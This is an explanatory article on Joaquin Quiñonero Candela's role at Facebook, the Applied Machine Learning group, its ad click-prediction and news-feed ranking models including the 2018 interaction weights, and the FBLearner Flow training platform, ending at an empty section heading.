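# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's Applied Machine Learning group and FBLearner Flow

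## How Quiñonero Candela came to lead Applied Machine Learning

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine-learning researcher who became an engineering manager. He joined Facebook's advertising team in 2012 and later became the first head of its Applied Machine Learning group (AML). The group's engineers put machine learning into the company's products and ran the tools that other teams used to do the same. The best known of those tools was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform on which engineers with little training in machine learning could build and deploy models.

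By the mid-2010s, such models helped determine what well over a billion people saw on Facebook. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, the journalist Karen Hao (2021) argued that models tuned to keep people using the site had also favoured falsehood and extremism. She told the story largely through Quiñonero Candela. He began working on the social effects of Facebook's algorithms in 2018 and was its technical lead for responsible AI until September 2021, according to his biography in MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives*. He later joined OpenAI, where he oversaw Preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he had moved that year to lead recruiting, his latest known post.

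### Models, features and ranking

Suppose a woman opens Facebook, and her friends have published two hundred posts since her last visit. One is a photograph of a new puppy. Facebook has to decide where to put it in her feed.

A *model* is a program that makes predictions about new cases, and engineers fit its behaviour to example data instead of writing it out rule by rule. Here it predicts how likely she is to press "like" on the puppy. Its inputs are *features*, such as how often she has liked pictures of dogs before or how often she comments on this friend's posts. In *training*, engineers fit the model by supplying a very large number of past cases in which they know whether the person pressed "like", and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions come close to what those people did. *Inference* is the live use of the fitted model, which takes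 the features for this woman and this photograph and returns a probability, perhaps 12 per cent. *Ranking* means scoring every candidate post and putting the posts in order, so that the puppy appears above a post with a score of 5 per cent. Advertisements work in much the same way, with a click in place of a "like".

*Engagement* is measured use of the product: clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. Hao reports that one of Facebook's many measures of it was L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. The "like" that the model predicts is a form of engagement, and Facebook's engineers also look at engagement when they decide whether a new model is better than the old one.

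### From Bing to Facebook's advertisements

Quiñonero Candela earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and held research posts in Germany. He also taught a new machine-learning course at the University of Cambridge, according to his biography from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit on whose board he sat. By early 2012 he was a manager in Microsoft Research's British office. His team used machine learning to get more people to click on the advertisements beside results in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The team was less than a year old, and few large technology companies had put much money into machine learning.

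In March 2012, Quiñonero Candela visited a friend who worked at Facebook. According to Hao, he watched a single engineer make a major change to the website, which would have taken a lot of paperwork at Microsoft. Within a week he had interviewed and signed an offer.

Facebook was about to go public and needed its advertising to earn more. Quiñonero Candela recalled to podcast host Lukas Biewald, in Weights & Biases' *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, that he arrived in the middle of the year to find flat revenue and few people who knew machine learning. Hussein Mehanna, an engineer who joined the same year, started in a machine-learning department of three, according to the podcast TWIML (2019). One of the main ways to raise revenue was to better predict which advertisements each person would click on. Facebook also had more to predict, because people were moving from the website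 to their phones and it had begun to show advertisements there too.

He was struck most by how long new models took to reach the live product. An engineer with an idea for a better click-prediction model might wait six weeks, sometimes two months. His engineers could replace the existing model, which was rather plain, with a neural network, a more flexible kind of model made of layers of simple units that learn together. Or they could keep the plain model, which still improved whenever somebody tuned it, and make it much quicker to change. He chose the second option and set the goal of putting new models into production every week.

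Much of the delay came from how engineers worked rather than from the mathematics. They ran experiments on their own development servers, with settings that colleagues could not easily copy, and teams working on different kinds of advertisement unknowingly repeated one another's work. The remedy was to automate the routine steps and let everyone see everyone else's experiments, but this took engineers away from the models. Quiñonero Candela recalled that over coffee at the end of 2012, his manager asked why the team was releasing so few models, and he had to answer that it would release even fewer for a while.

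Hao writes that within a year the time to build, train and test a model had fallen from six to eight weeks to one. The starting figure matches Quiñonero Candela's own. The one-week figure is a little less certain, because in the podcast he described weekly releases as a target that set off five years of work. A week is believable for the advertising models that his team knew best, but it shouldn't be read as the normal pace across Facebook in 2013.

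The team that ranked the news feed joined the effort in the summer of 2013, after the advertising engineers had results to show. Predicting likes and shares on friends' posts requires different data from predicting clicks on advertisements, but building the models is similar enough for the two teams to share tools. Quiñonero Candela told Biewald that he had never intended to build a company-wide group. He had deliberately kept the project narrow, with a couple of dozen people who shared the same frustration, and let it grow from there.

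### One group for research, another for products

The improved feed and the progress researchers elsewhere were making in AI caught the attention of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer. According to Hao, the two men wanted Facebook to keep growing past its first billion users and decided to invest heavily in AI through two separate teams.

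One was Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a basic research laboratory. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to run it in December 2013. At Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, LeCun had developed convolutional neural networks, a type of model that became central to image recognition. He kept a part-time professorship at New York University while running FAIR. On the laboratory's fifth anniversary, Facebook said its purpose was to "advance the state of the art of AI through open research", and its scientists published most of what they found. AML had the more practical job of putting such methods into products people used.

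In *Inside Facebook’s Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, Stacey Higginbotham (2016) reported for *Fortune* that AML had about 100 people and FAIR about 50 researchers. Quiñonero Candela told her that one could think of AML as FAIR's commercialisation arm, though Schroepfer added that some of the research would never reach a product. By then, Facebook had replaced Microsoft's translation service with its own models, which translated two billion feed items a day. Its engineers had also used AML's platform to caption photographs for visually impaired users, and to estimate from satellite images where people live so that the company could plan internet access in poorer countries.

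Quiñonero Candela wanted a shared group because of his previous job at Microsoft. He said good ideas could not spread quickly there because each new algorithm stayed within one team. Higginbotham writes that Microsoft had no separate group for turning research into products, and that a researcher might instead work directly with someone on a product team. That can serve one product well, but it makes nobody responsible for taking the idea to other products. Quiñonero Candela wanted AML to resemble Facebook's infrastructure team, which supplied storage and networking so reliably that other engineers hardly thought about them. He later gave Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing service, as an example of the benefit. Its feed had always shown the newest posts first. Engineers assigned to rank it could open the system that already ranked Facebook's news feed, see which features worked best there,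 and borrow them.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that this would work. He told Higginbotham that most models do not generalise, and that almost every large company he could think of had built a common platform only to discover that each application needed something different. Moore was right about the models, since a model trained to recognise spam is useless for choosing advertisements. But much of what AML offered was a way of producing models, including training procedures, data handling and records of past experiments, which carry over more easily.

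Moore had expected a gap between the platform's builders and the product teams, but LeCun's later account suggests that it opened between the builders and the scientists. In *The Network Effect*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, he called AML a victim of its own success because so many teams wanted its platforms that the group drifted away from FAIR, the laboratory whose discoveries it was supposed to pass on. Facebook then moved much of its AI work into the product groups and returned AML to projects closer to research.

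### When the group began

Published dates for AML differ by about a year and a half. Hao writes that Facebook promoted Quiñonero Candela to lead it three months after recruiting LeCun, that is, in about March 2014. Higginbotham, writing in April 2016, called the group "newly created" and said Facebook had formed it in September 2015.

A third piece of evidence is the notice for a talk Quiñonero Candela gave at the Max Planck campus in Tübingen on 11 August 2014. The biography in the notice, *Examples of Machine Learning and Data Science at Facebook* (2014), describes him as a director of engineering in charge of Advertising Optimization and does not mention an applied machine-learning group. Speakers do reuse old biographies, so this alone cannot rule out a promotion in March. Still, it would be odd for him to leave out a new and much broader post five months after starting it.

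LeCun said that AML did not exist when he arrived and that he pushed for its creation. His account fits either date, although three months would have been a short time for a newcomer to get the group created while also staffing a laboratory.

The accounts would be consistent if Quiñonero Candela took on some wider responsibility for machine learning in early 2014 while still running advertising optimisation, and the group got its name and formal shape in September 2015. This is a guess, since nobody involved has described such a sequence. September 2015 is the better-supported date for the group as a formal unit, because Higginbotham interviewed both Quiñonero Candela and Schroepfer within months of it, while Hao was writing roughly seven years after the date she gives for his promotion. It is certain only that Quiñonero Candela was in charge of AML by April 2016.

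The difference affects whether FBLearner Flow began under AML. Facebook's announcement, *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, says the company's engineers began work on the platform in late 2014, and Michael Feldman's *Facebook Lifts Curtain on Its Machine Learning Platform* dates its first deployment to 2015. If Hao is right about the promotion, Quiñonero Candela started the platform as head of AML, as she reports. If Higginbotham is right, the platform is older than the group, and AML took over a project that was already well under way.

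### How much of the credit is his

Hao credits Quiñonero Candela with creating some of Facebook's first algorithms for matching content to people's interests, spreading them through the company, and building FBLearner Flow. The first claim is somewhat overstated. Schroepfer told Higginbotham that Facebook first tried machine learning on the news feed in 2006, six years before Quiñonero Candela arrived. Quiñonero Candela himself told Weights & Biases that Facebook already had a working system for predicting clicks on advertisements when he joined.

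Mehanna has the strongest competing claim to the platform. In a biography for a 2016 conference run by MLconf, he described himself as "the original developer on the Ads ML platform", which had grown into a company-wide system serving more than 30 teams. He had also come from Microsoft, where he worked on search suggestions for Bing. Angela Guess, quoting a report by Hope Reese of TechRepublic, says he described Facebook's AI platform in 2012 as "a snowball of complexity" that slowed everyone down. "We had to do something," he said. VentureBeat interviewed Mehanna, by then director of Core Machine Learning, for *Facebook details its company-wide machine learning platform, FBLearner Flow* when Facebook first talked publicly about the system in May 2016. He is also one of four inventors on a Facebook patent application, *Machine Learning Model Tracking Platform*, by Bowers, Agarwal and colleagues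 (2016). Quiñonero Candela is not among the four, but a patent lists the people who devised a particular invention and would normally leave out a manager who had only decided that it was worth building.

Jeffrey Dunn, the software engineer who wrote the public announcement of Flow, had worked on click prediction at Microsoft before joining Facebook, according to The Next Platform. He probably knew the system closely, since he wrote the announcement, but this does not establish who designed it. LeCun has a stronger claim to the idea of the group than to its software. He had seen a research laboratory and an applied team work well side by side at AT&T, and he wanted the same at Facebook.

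Quiñonero Candela probably wrote little of Flow himself. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a post he wrote when he took up a hands-on internship at OpenAI in 2025, in which he said he had last committed code eleven years earlier. That would have been in about 2014, the year work on Flow began.

Quiñonero Candela contributed as a manager. He put faster experiments ahead of cleverer models and persuaded his superiors to accept a slow period while the tools were built. He also brought in the feed team and then ran a group of about a hundred people. Most of this rests on his own recollection, as Mehanna's claim rests on his, and both men had an interest in the story. But the two accounts do not really conflict, since one man could have written the first version of the platform while the other secured the time and users it needed. Quiñonero Candela's own biography,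 in Bay Area Science's notice for a Stanford talk, *Joaquin Candela, Director of Applied Machine Learning, Facebook* (2018), divides the credit in roughly the same way, crediting him with building the AML team and the team with building the platform.

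## How models predicted clicks and ranked the feed

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, a 2014 paper by Xinran He and ten co-authors, describes Facebook's click prediction model. Quiñonero Candela is the last-named author. The model estimated how likely a person was to click on a given ad. Facebook then had more than 750 million daily users and over a million active advertisers.

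Facebook needed to predict the actual probability of a click because advertisers bid for clicks and paid only when they got them. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and a games company bids 50 cents. If a woman has a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the shoes and a 5 per cent chance of clicking on the game, showing her the shoes earns 2 cents on average and the game 2.5 cents, so the lower bid should win. If the model wrongly estimated the chance for the game at 3 per cent, the shoes would win. The model would still have ranked the two advertisements correctly by likelihood of a click, but Facebook would have shown the less profitable one.

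### From decision trees to a click probability

The 2014 model works in two stages. The first uses *decision trees*. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and each path through it ends at a *leaf*. One leaf might hold everyone who has clicked on this advertiser's ads before and is now using a phone. Engineers build the trees one after another by *boosting*, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

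Normally each leaf holds a number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. He and colleagues recorded only which leaf was reached by each *impression*, meaning one showing of one advertisement to one person. Their illustration has two trees, the first with three leaves and the second with two. An impression that lands in the second leaf of the first tree and the first leaf of the second becomes the string [0,1,0,1,0]. The first three digits stand for the leaves of the first tree and the last two for those of the second, with a one for each leaf reached and a zero for the others.

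The second stage is *logistic regression*. It assigns a weight to every position in the string, adds up the weights wherever there is a one, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(constant + sum of weights))

In an invented example, if the constant is −4 and the two leaves have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the total is −2.7 and the click probability is about 6.3 per cent.

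The two stages make up for each other's weaknesses. Logistic regression adds up the effect of each feature separately, so on its own it misses cases such as using a phone mattering only for people who have clicked before, unless an engineer adds that combination by hand. The trees find such combinations automatically, but they are slow to build. Xinran He and colleagues warned that building several hundred trees could take more than 24 hours, whereas the regression weights can be updated almost continuously as new clicks arrive. They therefore suggested rebuilding the trees every day or two and updating the weights in between.

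### How much each part helped

The paper's main measure of accuracy is *normalised entropy*. It compares the model's errors with those of a crude rival that predicts the average click rate for everybody:

model's loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

rival's loss = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

normalised entropy = model's loss ÷ rival's loss

Here N is the number of impressions, yᵢ is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not, pᵢ is the model's prediction for that impression, and p is the share of all impressions that led to a click. A prediction of 6 per cent has a loss of 2.81 if the person clicks and 0.06 if not. A score of 1 means that the model is no better than always predicting p, and lower is better. The division is needed because clicks are rare. If one impression in a thousand leads to a click, even always predicting p gives a loss of only about 0.008, so a low loss alone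 does not show that a model predicts well.

He and his colleagues set the normalised entropy of the trees alone at 100 per cent. Logistic regression alone scored 99.43 per cent, and the combination scored 96.58 per cent. The abstract gives the improvement as over 3 per cent on either method, which is correct for the trees (3.4 per cent) but slightly overstated for the regression (2.9 per cent). A gain of this size mattered because it applied to every advertisement Facebook chose.

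Fresh data also improved predictions, which grew worse with each day after training. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered normalised entropy by about 1 per cent. Retraining fits an existing design to newer clicks, whereas the weekly releases that Quiñonero Candela had set as a goal in 2012 were new models.

The choice of features mattered most. The ten most important features accounted for about half of the total importance in the trees, while the last 300 contributed less than 1 per cent. All of the top ten recorded past behaviour, such as how often people had clicked on this advertisement in the previous week or how often this person clicked on advertisements in general. Using only historical features reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while using only contextual features, such as the time of day and the type of device, reduced it by about 4.5 per cent. Contextual features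 were still useful for new users and new advertisements, which have no history.

The team could also train on a tenth of the impressions and lose only about 1 per cent in accuracy. Because almost all impressions end without a click, the engineers could instead keep every click and discard most of the non-clicks. They got their best result by keeping 2.5 per cent of the non-clicks. This makes the predictions too high, since a true click rate of 0.1 per cent looks like nearly 4 per cent in the reduced data. If the model predicts p and the engineers kept a fraction w of the non-clicks, the corrected probability is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/w).

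### From clicks to a score for each post

In 2010 Facebook still ordered the news feed with a much simpler formula called EdgeRank, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A post's priority rose with the viewer's affinity for the person who posted it and with a weight for the type of post, and fell as the post aged. Engineers wrote the affinity formula and set the weights by hand. If Schroepfer was right that Facebook first tried machine learning on the feed in 2006, EdgeRank used little of it.

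Machine learning then replaced EdgeRank, and from 2013 the feed team could use the advertising engineers' tools. Both the advertising system and the feed now started by predicting what a person would do. The feed had the added problem that people can like, comment on, share or hide a post, and predictions of these actions may rank posts differently. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, give the example of a user called Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article.

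Facebook's answer was to combine the predictions into one number. In outline:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The company's own clearest version is for Instagram. Meta (2023), as Facebook's parent company has been called since 2021, published the formula for Explore, the page where Instagram suggests new content. The formula multiplies the probability of a click by one weight and the probability of a like by another, adds the results, and subtracts a weighted probability that the person will ask to see less like it. Lada and colleagues describe the same kind of combination for Facebook's own feed in words, without the weights.

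In an invented example, post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a comment. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If a comment is worth 30 likes, A scores 0.20 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.50 and B scores 0.05 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.25, so B ranks first. The order changes once a comment is worth more than five likes, even though the predictions stay the same, and making them more accurate would not show which weight is right.

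People choose the weights, either directly or indirectly. Instagram's engineers can set a goal, limit how far other measures may fall, and let an automatic search find suitable weights. This sometimes takes more than a month, according to Meta.

The full calculation takes too much computing to run on every post. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the feed, simplified the process for the public to an inventory of posts, signals about them, predictions and a relevancy score. Lada and colleagues describe the intermediate steps. Juan's inventory contains more than a thousand posts, including some that he missed on earlier visits and some he has seen that his friends have since started discussing. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks score each of the 500 separately, and a last pass adjusts the order so that he does not get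 one video after another.

### The weights of 2018

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends and family. Documents later disclosed by the former product manager Frances Haugen show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using the site (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*).

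The feed team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on an internal note of December 2017, the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. The team also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual to estimate how many further posts people would write as a result. The second method measures what keeps people posting rather than what they find meaningful. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions before launch, and that likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking.

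| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | The unit for the other values |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 4 later in 2018; 1.5 in 2020; from September 2020 "angry" 0, "love" and "sad" 2 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 or 30 (reports differ) | None reported |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | Reshares 1.5 in 2020; comments stayed far above other interactions |

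A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or word fragments. Metz reports that an RSVP to an event was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Metz's figure is more reliable for the launch because she cites a note whose values are labeled as the final weights for the first half of 2018.

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. In the invented example, post B's 1.25 would fall to 0.375 if its likes and comments were all between strangers, and post A would rank first again with 0.50. The survey offered some support for this step, since people cared more about who responded to them than about how.

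These points counted interactions that had already happened, so they were first a measure of success. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ranking system used them as weights, multiplying each by the predicted probability of that interaction, adding up the results and adjusting for closeness. He calls this his best understanding, pieced together from public descriptions and leaked documents. It fits Meta's accounts well, but nobody outside the company has seen the complete formula.

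The heavy weight on emoji predated MSI. Facebook introduced it in 2017, while saying publicly that reactions counted only "a little more than likes", according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than pressing "like" and so signals a stronger response. Staff proposed separate values for different emotions in 2019, but all reactions kept the same weight until the following year. Even then the decision was partly about public relations. In July 2020 employees choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" asked the communications staff which would be easier to defend to outsiders, Metz reports.

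Other terms in the score could outweigh all of these. Facebook gave live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage it, then capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Merrill and Oremus also describe a flaw that a data scientist found in 2019. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score, which still left a post with a billion points at the top of the feed.

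Another part of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after removing it in tests had reduced the spread of false content.

The change had mixed effects on engagement. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the fall in comments slowed. Metz quotes an internal review from November 2019 that found time spent on the feed had risen over 2018. These findings may be compatible, since the first concerns the whole platform and the second only the feed. The same review found that MSI had reduced the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries.

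Quiñonero Candela still headed AML when Facebook announced the change. Twelve days later, SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) named him as AML's current head. It reported a reorganisation that put Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, over both AML and FAIR. By April, Quiñonero Candela had left AML to work on responsible AI. The first weights were therefore set while he headed AML, and the 2020 revisions were made after he left. The December 2017 note attributes the decision to the feed team, and none of the three newsroom reports on the documents says he chose a weight.

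### What ranks advertisements and posts now

In November 2025 Meta's engineers described a newer advertising model, far larger than the trees and regression of 2014. The Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, is a neural network trained on long sequences of people's behaviour. The engineers use it to improve hundreds of smaller models that select and score the advertisements people see.

Retraining has also become faster. He and colleagues compared weekly and daily updates, but in 2023 Meta said it could update Explore's neural networks every hour. One of these networks predicts several actions at once, such as clicks and likes, and scores only the best 100 candidates from an earlier stage that uses less computation.

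Meta's public page about ranking now lists more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed. The group that Meta uses most often includes predictions of whether a person will share a post, spend time viewing it or "meaningfully interact" with it through some combination of actions. The next group includes separate predictions of a like and a comment, and a survey-based prediction of whether the person will find the post worth their time. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* also lists the chance that someone will scroll past without engaging. A predicted "angry" reaction, which once added five points, now moves a post down. Meta says the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the type of post, but the page gives no weights.

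## How FBLearner Flow trained, tested and spread models

When Facebook announced FBLearner Flow in May 2016, its engineers said the biggest gains in accuracy had often come from quick experiments with features and settings rather than from fundamentally different algorithms. An engineer might need hundreds of attempts to find one change that helped. The older pipeline systems the team had looked at made this slow, because most could not rerun a pipeline with different inputs, store its results in an orderly way or try a range of settings.

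An engineer might want to know whether a click model would do better with 600 decision trees than with 500. Without a shared system, she would have to copy a colleague's scripts, find out which data he used, change the number and compare the results by hand. In Flow, she could search for his experiment, open it, change one setting and launch it again.

### The iris example

An *operator* in Flow is one step that runs on a single machine, such as splitting a table in two. A *workflow* joins operators into a complete training pipeline. Engineers wrote both as Python functions and added a tag that determined how Flow treated them.

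Facebook illustrated this with a classic data set of iris flowers, which lists the measurements of their petals and sepals and the species of each flower. The workflow also takes a second table of flowers whose species is unknown. It has four steps, shown here with invented running times:

1. Split the table of known flowers at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent held back (1 minute).
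2. Train a decision tree on the 80 per cent (30 minutes).
3. Measure the tree's errors on the 20 per cent (5 minutes).
4. Use the tree to predict the species of the unknown flowers (10 minutes).

Flow handles the workflow in two stages. In the first, it runs through the function without doing the actual work, and each operator returns a *future*, a placeholder for a result that does not exist yet. Steps 3 and 4 both take the placeholder for the trained tree as an input, so Flow records that they must wait for step 2. By the end of this stage, it has a map of which steps depend on which. In the second stage, it runs each step as soon as the steps it depends on have finished.

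The four steps take 46 minutes when run one after another. But steps 3 and 4 do not depend on each other, so Flow can run them at the same time and finish in 1 + 30 + 10 = 41 minutes. An engineer comparing ten trees with different settings would save much more time, because the work would take 1 + 10 × 45 = 451 minutes in sequence but still 41 minutes if enough machines are free. Flow uses each operator's stated memory and processing needs to find a machine with room for it, then moves the code and data there.

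Facebook sometimes accepted training fewer models in return for faster results. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pool of machines that could train 100 models in four days, an average of 25 a day. Spreading each model over five times as many machines reduced the pool's output to 20 models a day but shortened the wait for a result from four days to one.

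### Forms, features and live predictions

Every workflow declares the type of each input and output. The iris workflow, for example, expects a table with four columns of numbers and one of text. If the column for sepal width is missing, Flow stops with an error. This check matters more for real experiments, some of which ran for days. Facebook's published code declares one measure of error (mean squared error) as an output but returns another (log loss).

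Flow also used these declarations to build the launch form. The form showed a menu of data sets if the workflow needed a table, and a search box with suggestions if it needed features. An engineer who had never written a workflow could therefore train a model by filling in the form. AML maintained ready-made workflows for common methods, including the boosted trees and logistic regression of the 2014 click model, and any engineer could add another for the whole company to use.

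At first the platform mostly covered training. Aditya Kalro, an engineering manager who worked on it, told TWIML that data and features offered the biggest return but that "we had zero tooling for it at the time". His team later added what Hazelwood and colleagues call the FBLearner Feature Store, a catalogue of programs that calculate features. Teams could look through it for features others had built, and use the same program in training and in live prediction. Otherwise, training might count a person's clicks over the past seven days while the live system counted them since Monday, and the model would receive different inputs from those it was fitted to.

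A third tool, FBLearner Predictor, used models trained in Flow to make live predictions. Product teams could send requests to it as a shared service or build it into their own servers. Hao writes that these tools let engineers with little AI experience train and deploy a model within days.

### The launch test

A model that did well on old data still had to pass a trial on real users. Hao's account of this process draws on Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. A team tried its new model on a small percentage of users and measured how their likes, comments and shares changed. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model and kept monitoring it. Every few days Gade's engineers received an alert that likes or comments were down, and had to find the cause and decide whether any models needed retraining.

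According to Hao, models meant to catch posts that broke Facebook's rules went through the same test. This is central to her charge that the process favoured harmful content.

L6/7, the share of users who logged in on six of the past seven days, measures whether people keep coming back, while likes and comments measure what they do during a visit. Hao mentions L6/7 as a target for earlier design work, such as changing how often Facebook sent notifications. She does not say that a model had to reach a particular L6/7 to pass.

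Even a small share of Facebook's users is a very large sample, which lets engineers detect tiny effects. Suppose a new model raises L6/7 from 60 to 60.2 per cent. When engineers compare two groups of n people, the typical difference due to chance is about √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n). That is 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 people in each group, which would hide the improvement, but only 0.07 points with a million in each, which is small enough for engineers to detect it. A million people were less than a thousandth of Facebook's users in 2016, so many tests could run at once. Lees and Martin Montull (2025) counted thousands of experiments running at the same time in Meta's advertising system alone.

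Engineers also weigh a gain against its cost. In Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), Instagram's engineers wrote that it might be worth doubling their computing costs to raise time spent on the app by 1 per cent, but probably not by 0.05 per cent.

### How many models, and how many in use

Facebook and its engineers released most of the early usage figures within a year. Higginbotham reported the first. Others come from Facebook's announcement, the agenda of the Facebook-hosted engineering conference @Scale (2016), and Kalro (2017), in *Machine Learning at Scale*.

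| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | About 750 engineers and 40 product teams | Users of Flow | Higginbotham |
| April 2016 | More than 500,000 | Workflow runs that month | Facebook |
| May 2016 | More than 25 per cent | Share of Facebook's engineering team using Flow | Facebook |
| May 2016 | More than 1 million | Models trained since the platform began | Facebook |
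| May 2016 | More than 6 million a second | Live predictions | Facebook |
| August 2016 | More than 1,000 | Engineers using Flow each month | @Scale |
| August 2016 | More than 600,000 | Models trained in a month | @Scale |
| January 2017 | Tens of thousands | Models trained each week, for more than 50 teams | Kalro |

The figures in the last two rows are not quite consistent, because 600,000 a month is about 140,000 a week, which is more than "tens of thousands". The monthly figure comes from the August talk Kalro gave with his colleague Pierre Andrews, and the weekly figure comes from Kalro's speaker's biography, which also mentions only "hundreds" of engineers and may have been out of date. By either figure, Facebook was training roughly 100,000 models a month or more.

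Most of these must have been experiments that never reached the public. An engineer who tries 200 settings trains 200 models and releases one at most. None of the figures from 2016 shows how many models were in live use. By the end of 2017 there were at least 2,000, because Hazelwood and colleagues report that Facebook translated in more than 2,000 directions, such as English to Spanish, with a separate model for each. In May 2025, @Scale (2025) reported that about 20,000 models were receiving updates on Meta's live machines, one-thirtieth of the number Facebook said it trained in a single month nine years earlier.

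Hazelwood and colleagues also show how much the work differed between services. The last column gives the computing capacity each service used for live predictions, relative to the smallest.

| Service | Retraining | Time per training run | Live computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed | Daily | Many hours | 100 |
| Search | Hourly | A few hours | 10 |
| Facer (face recognition) | After a set number of new photos | A few seconds | 10 |
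| Lumos (image understanding) | "Multi-monthly" | Many hours | 10 |
| Sigma (spam and other anomalies) | More than once a day | A few hours | 1 |
| Translation | Weekly | Days | 1 |
| Speech recognition | Weekly | Many hours | 1 |

The news feed accounts for 100 of the 133 units, or about three-quarters, but this share is rough because the figures are rounded to powers of ten and the list leaves out advertising. The daily retraining seems to conflict with Higginbotham's report that Facebook updated its models every 15 minutes to two hours. The likely explanation is that the feed team trained a model in full each day and then kept adjusting it as new data arrived, a two-step process that Hazelwood and colleagues describe.

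Their paper also examined what would happen if Facebook could not train models for a week, a month or six months. Advertising would suffer first, since a model one day old was measurably worse than a model one hour old. Models that detected offensive posts would also fall behind as people found new ways around them. Facebook was exposed to this risk because it had originally put all the graphics processors it used for training in one data-centre region, though it later decided to spread them out.

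*Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2020) reports that the number of training runs for Facebook's recommendation models, including those for the news feed and search, had risen sevenfold in eighteen months.

### Did one platform suit every team?

Andrew Moore had doubted that one platform could serve a whole company. According to Facebook's announcement, fewer than 150 people had written the workflows that all the other users of Flow ran. This shows that most users did not have to write a pipeline, but it is limited evidence against Moore's doubt because it does not show that teams used each other's pipelines. Divided among 40 teams, 150 authors would come to nearly four per team, so each team could have written its own workflows without sharing them with other teams.

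Instagram borrowed from the news feed's ranking system in 2016, which is a clearer case of reuse. But the reuse was about as easy as possible, because both products rank posts from people and accounts the user follows.

The range of work on the platform is better evidence against Moore. By the end of 2017 most of Facebook's machine-learning training ran through FBLearner, according to Hazelwood and colleagues, even though speech recognition and the news feed used different kinds of neural network and trained on different hardware. The platform also supported several software libraries for building such networks. Teams with little else in common could still use the same system to schedule jobs, record results and compare experiments.

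Instagram's later experience suggests Moore was right about some of the rest. According to an abstract for a talk at @Scale, at the start of 2023 Instagram ran roughly ten models on graphics processors, and engineers released and monitored them by hand. By May 2025 it had more than 1,000 models of all kinds in live use. Teams kept separate lists of their models, or none. When something broke, the engineer on duty had to ask a model's owner what the model did and how much it mattered.

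Instagram's engineers built a central register of models, partly to solve problems that Meta's general tools did not cover. They also automated releases. Previously, an engineer could spend two days working out how much traffic a new model could handle, and then had to move users to it about a fifth at a time. Automation cut the time to launch a model from days to hours, and the number of launches rose from a few a week to more than ten.

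Even these tools relied on earlier shared work. The register uses Meta's company-wide configuration system, and the engineers took their test of a model's health from the 2014 paper on predicting clicks. They check the model's normalised entropy and its *calibration*, the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate. If a model predicts that people will like 6 per cent of posts and they like 5 per cent, its calibration is 1.2, meaning it predicts too many likes. A model counts as stable only if both measures are within their normal range for every action it predicts.

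### Rebuilding Flow

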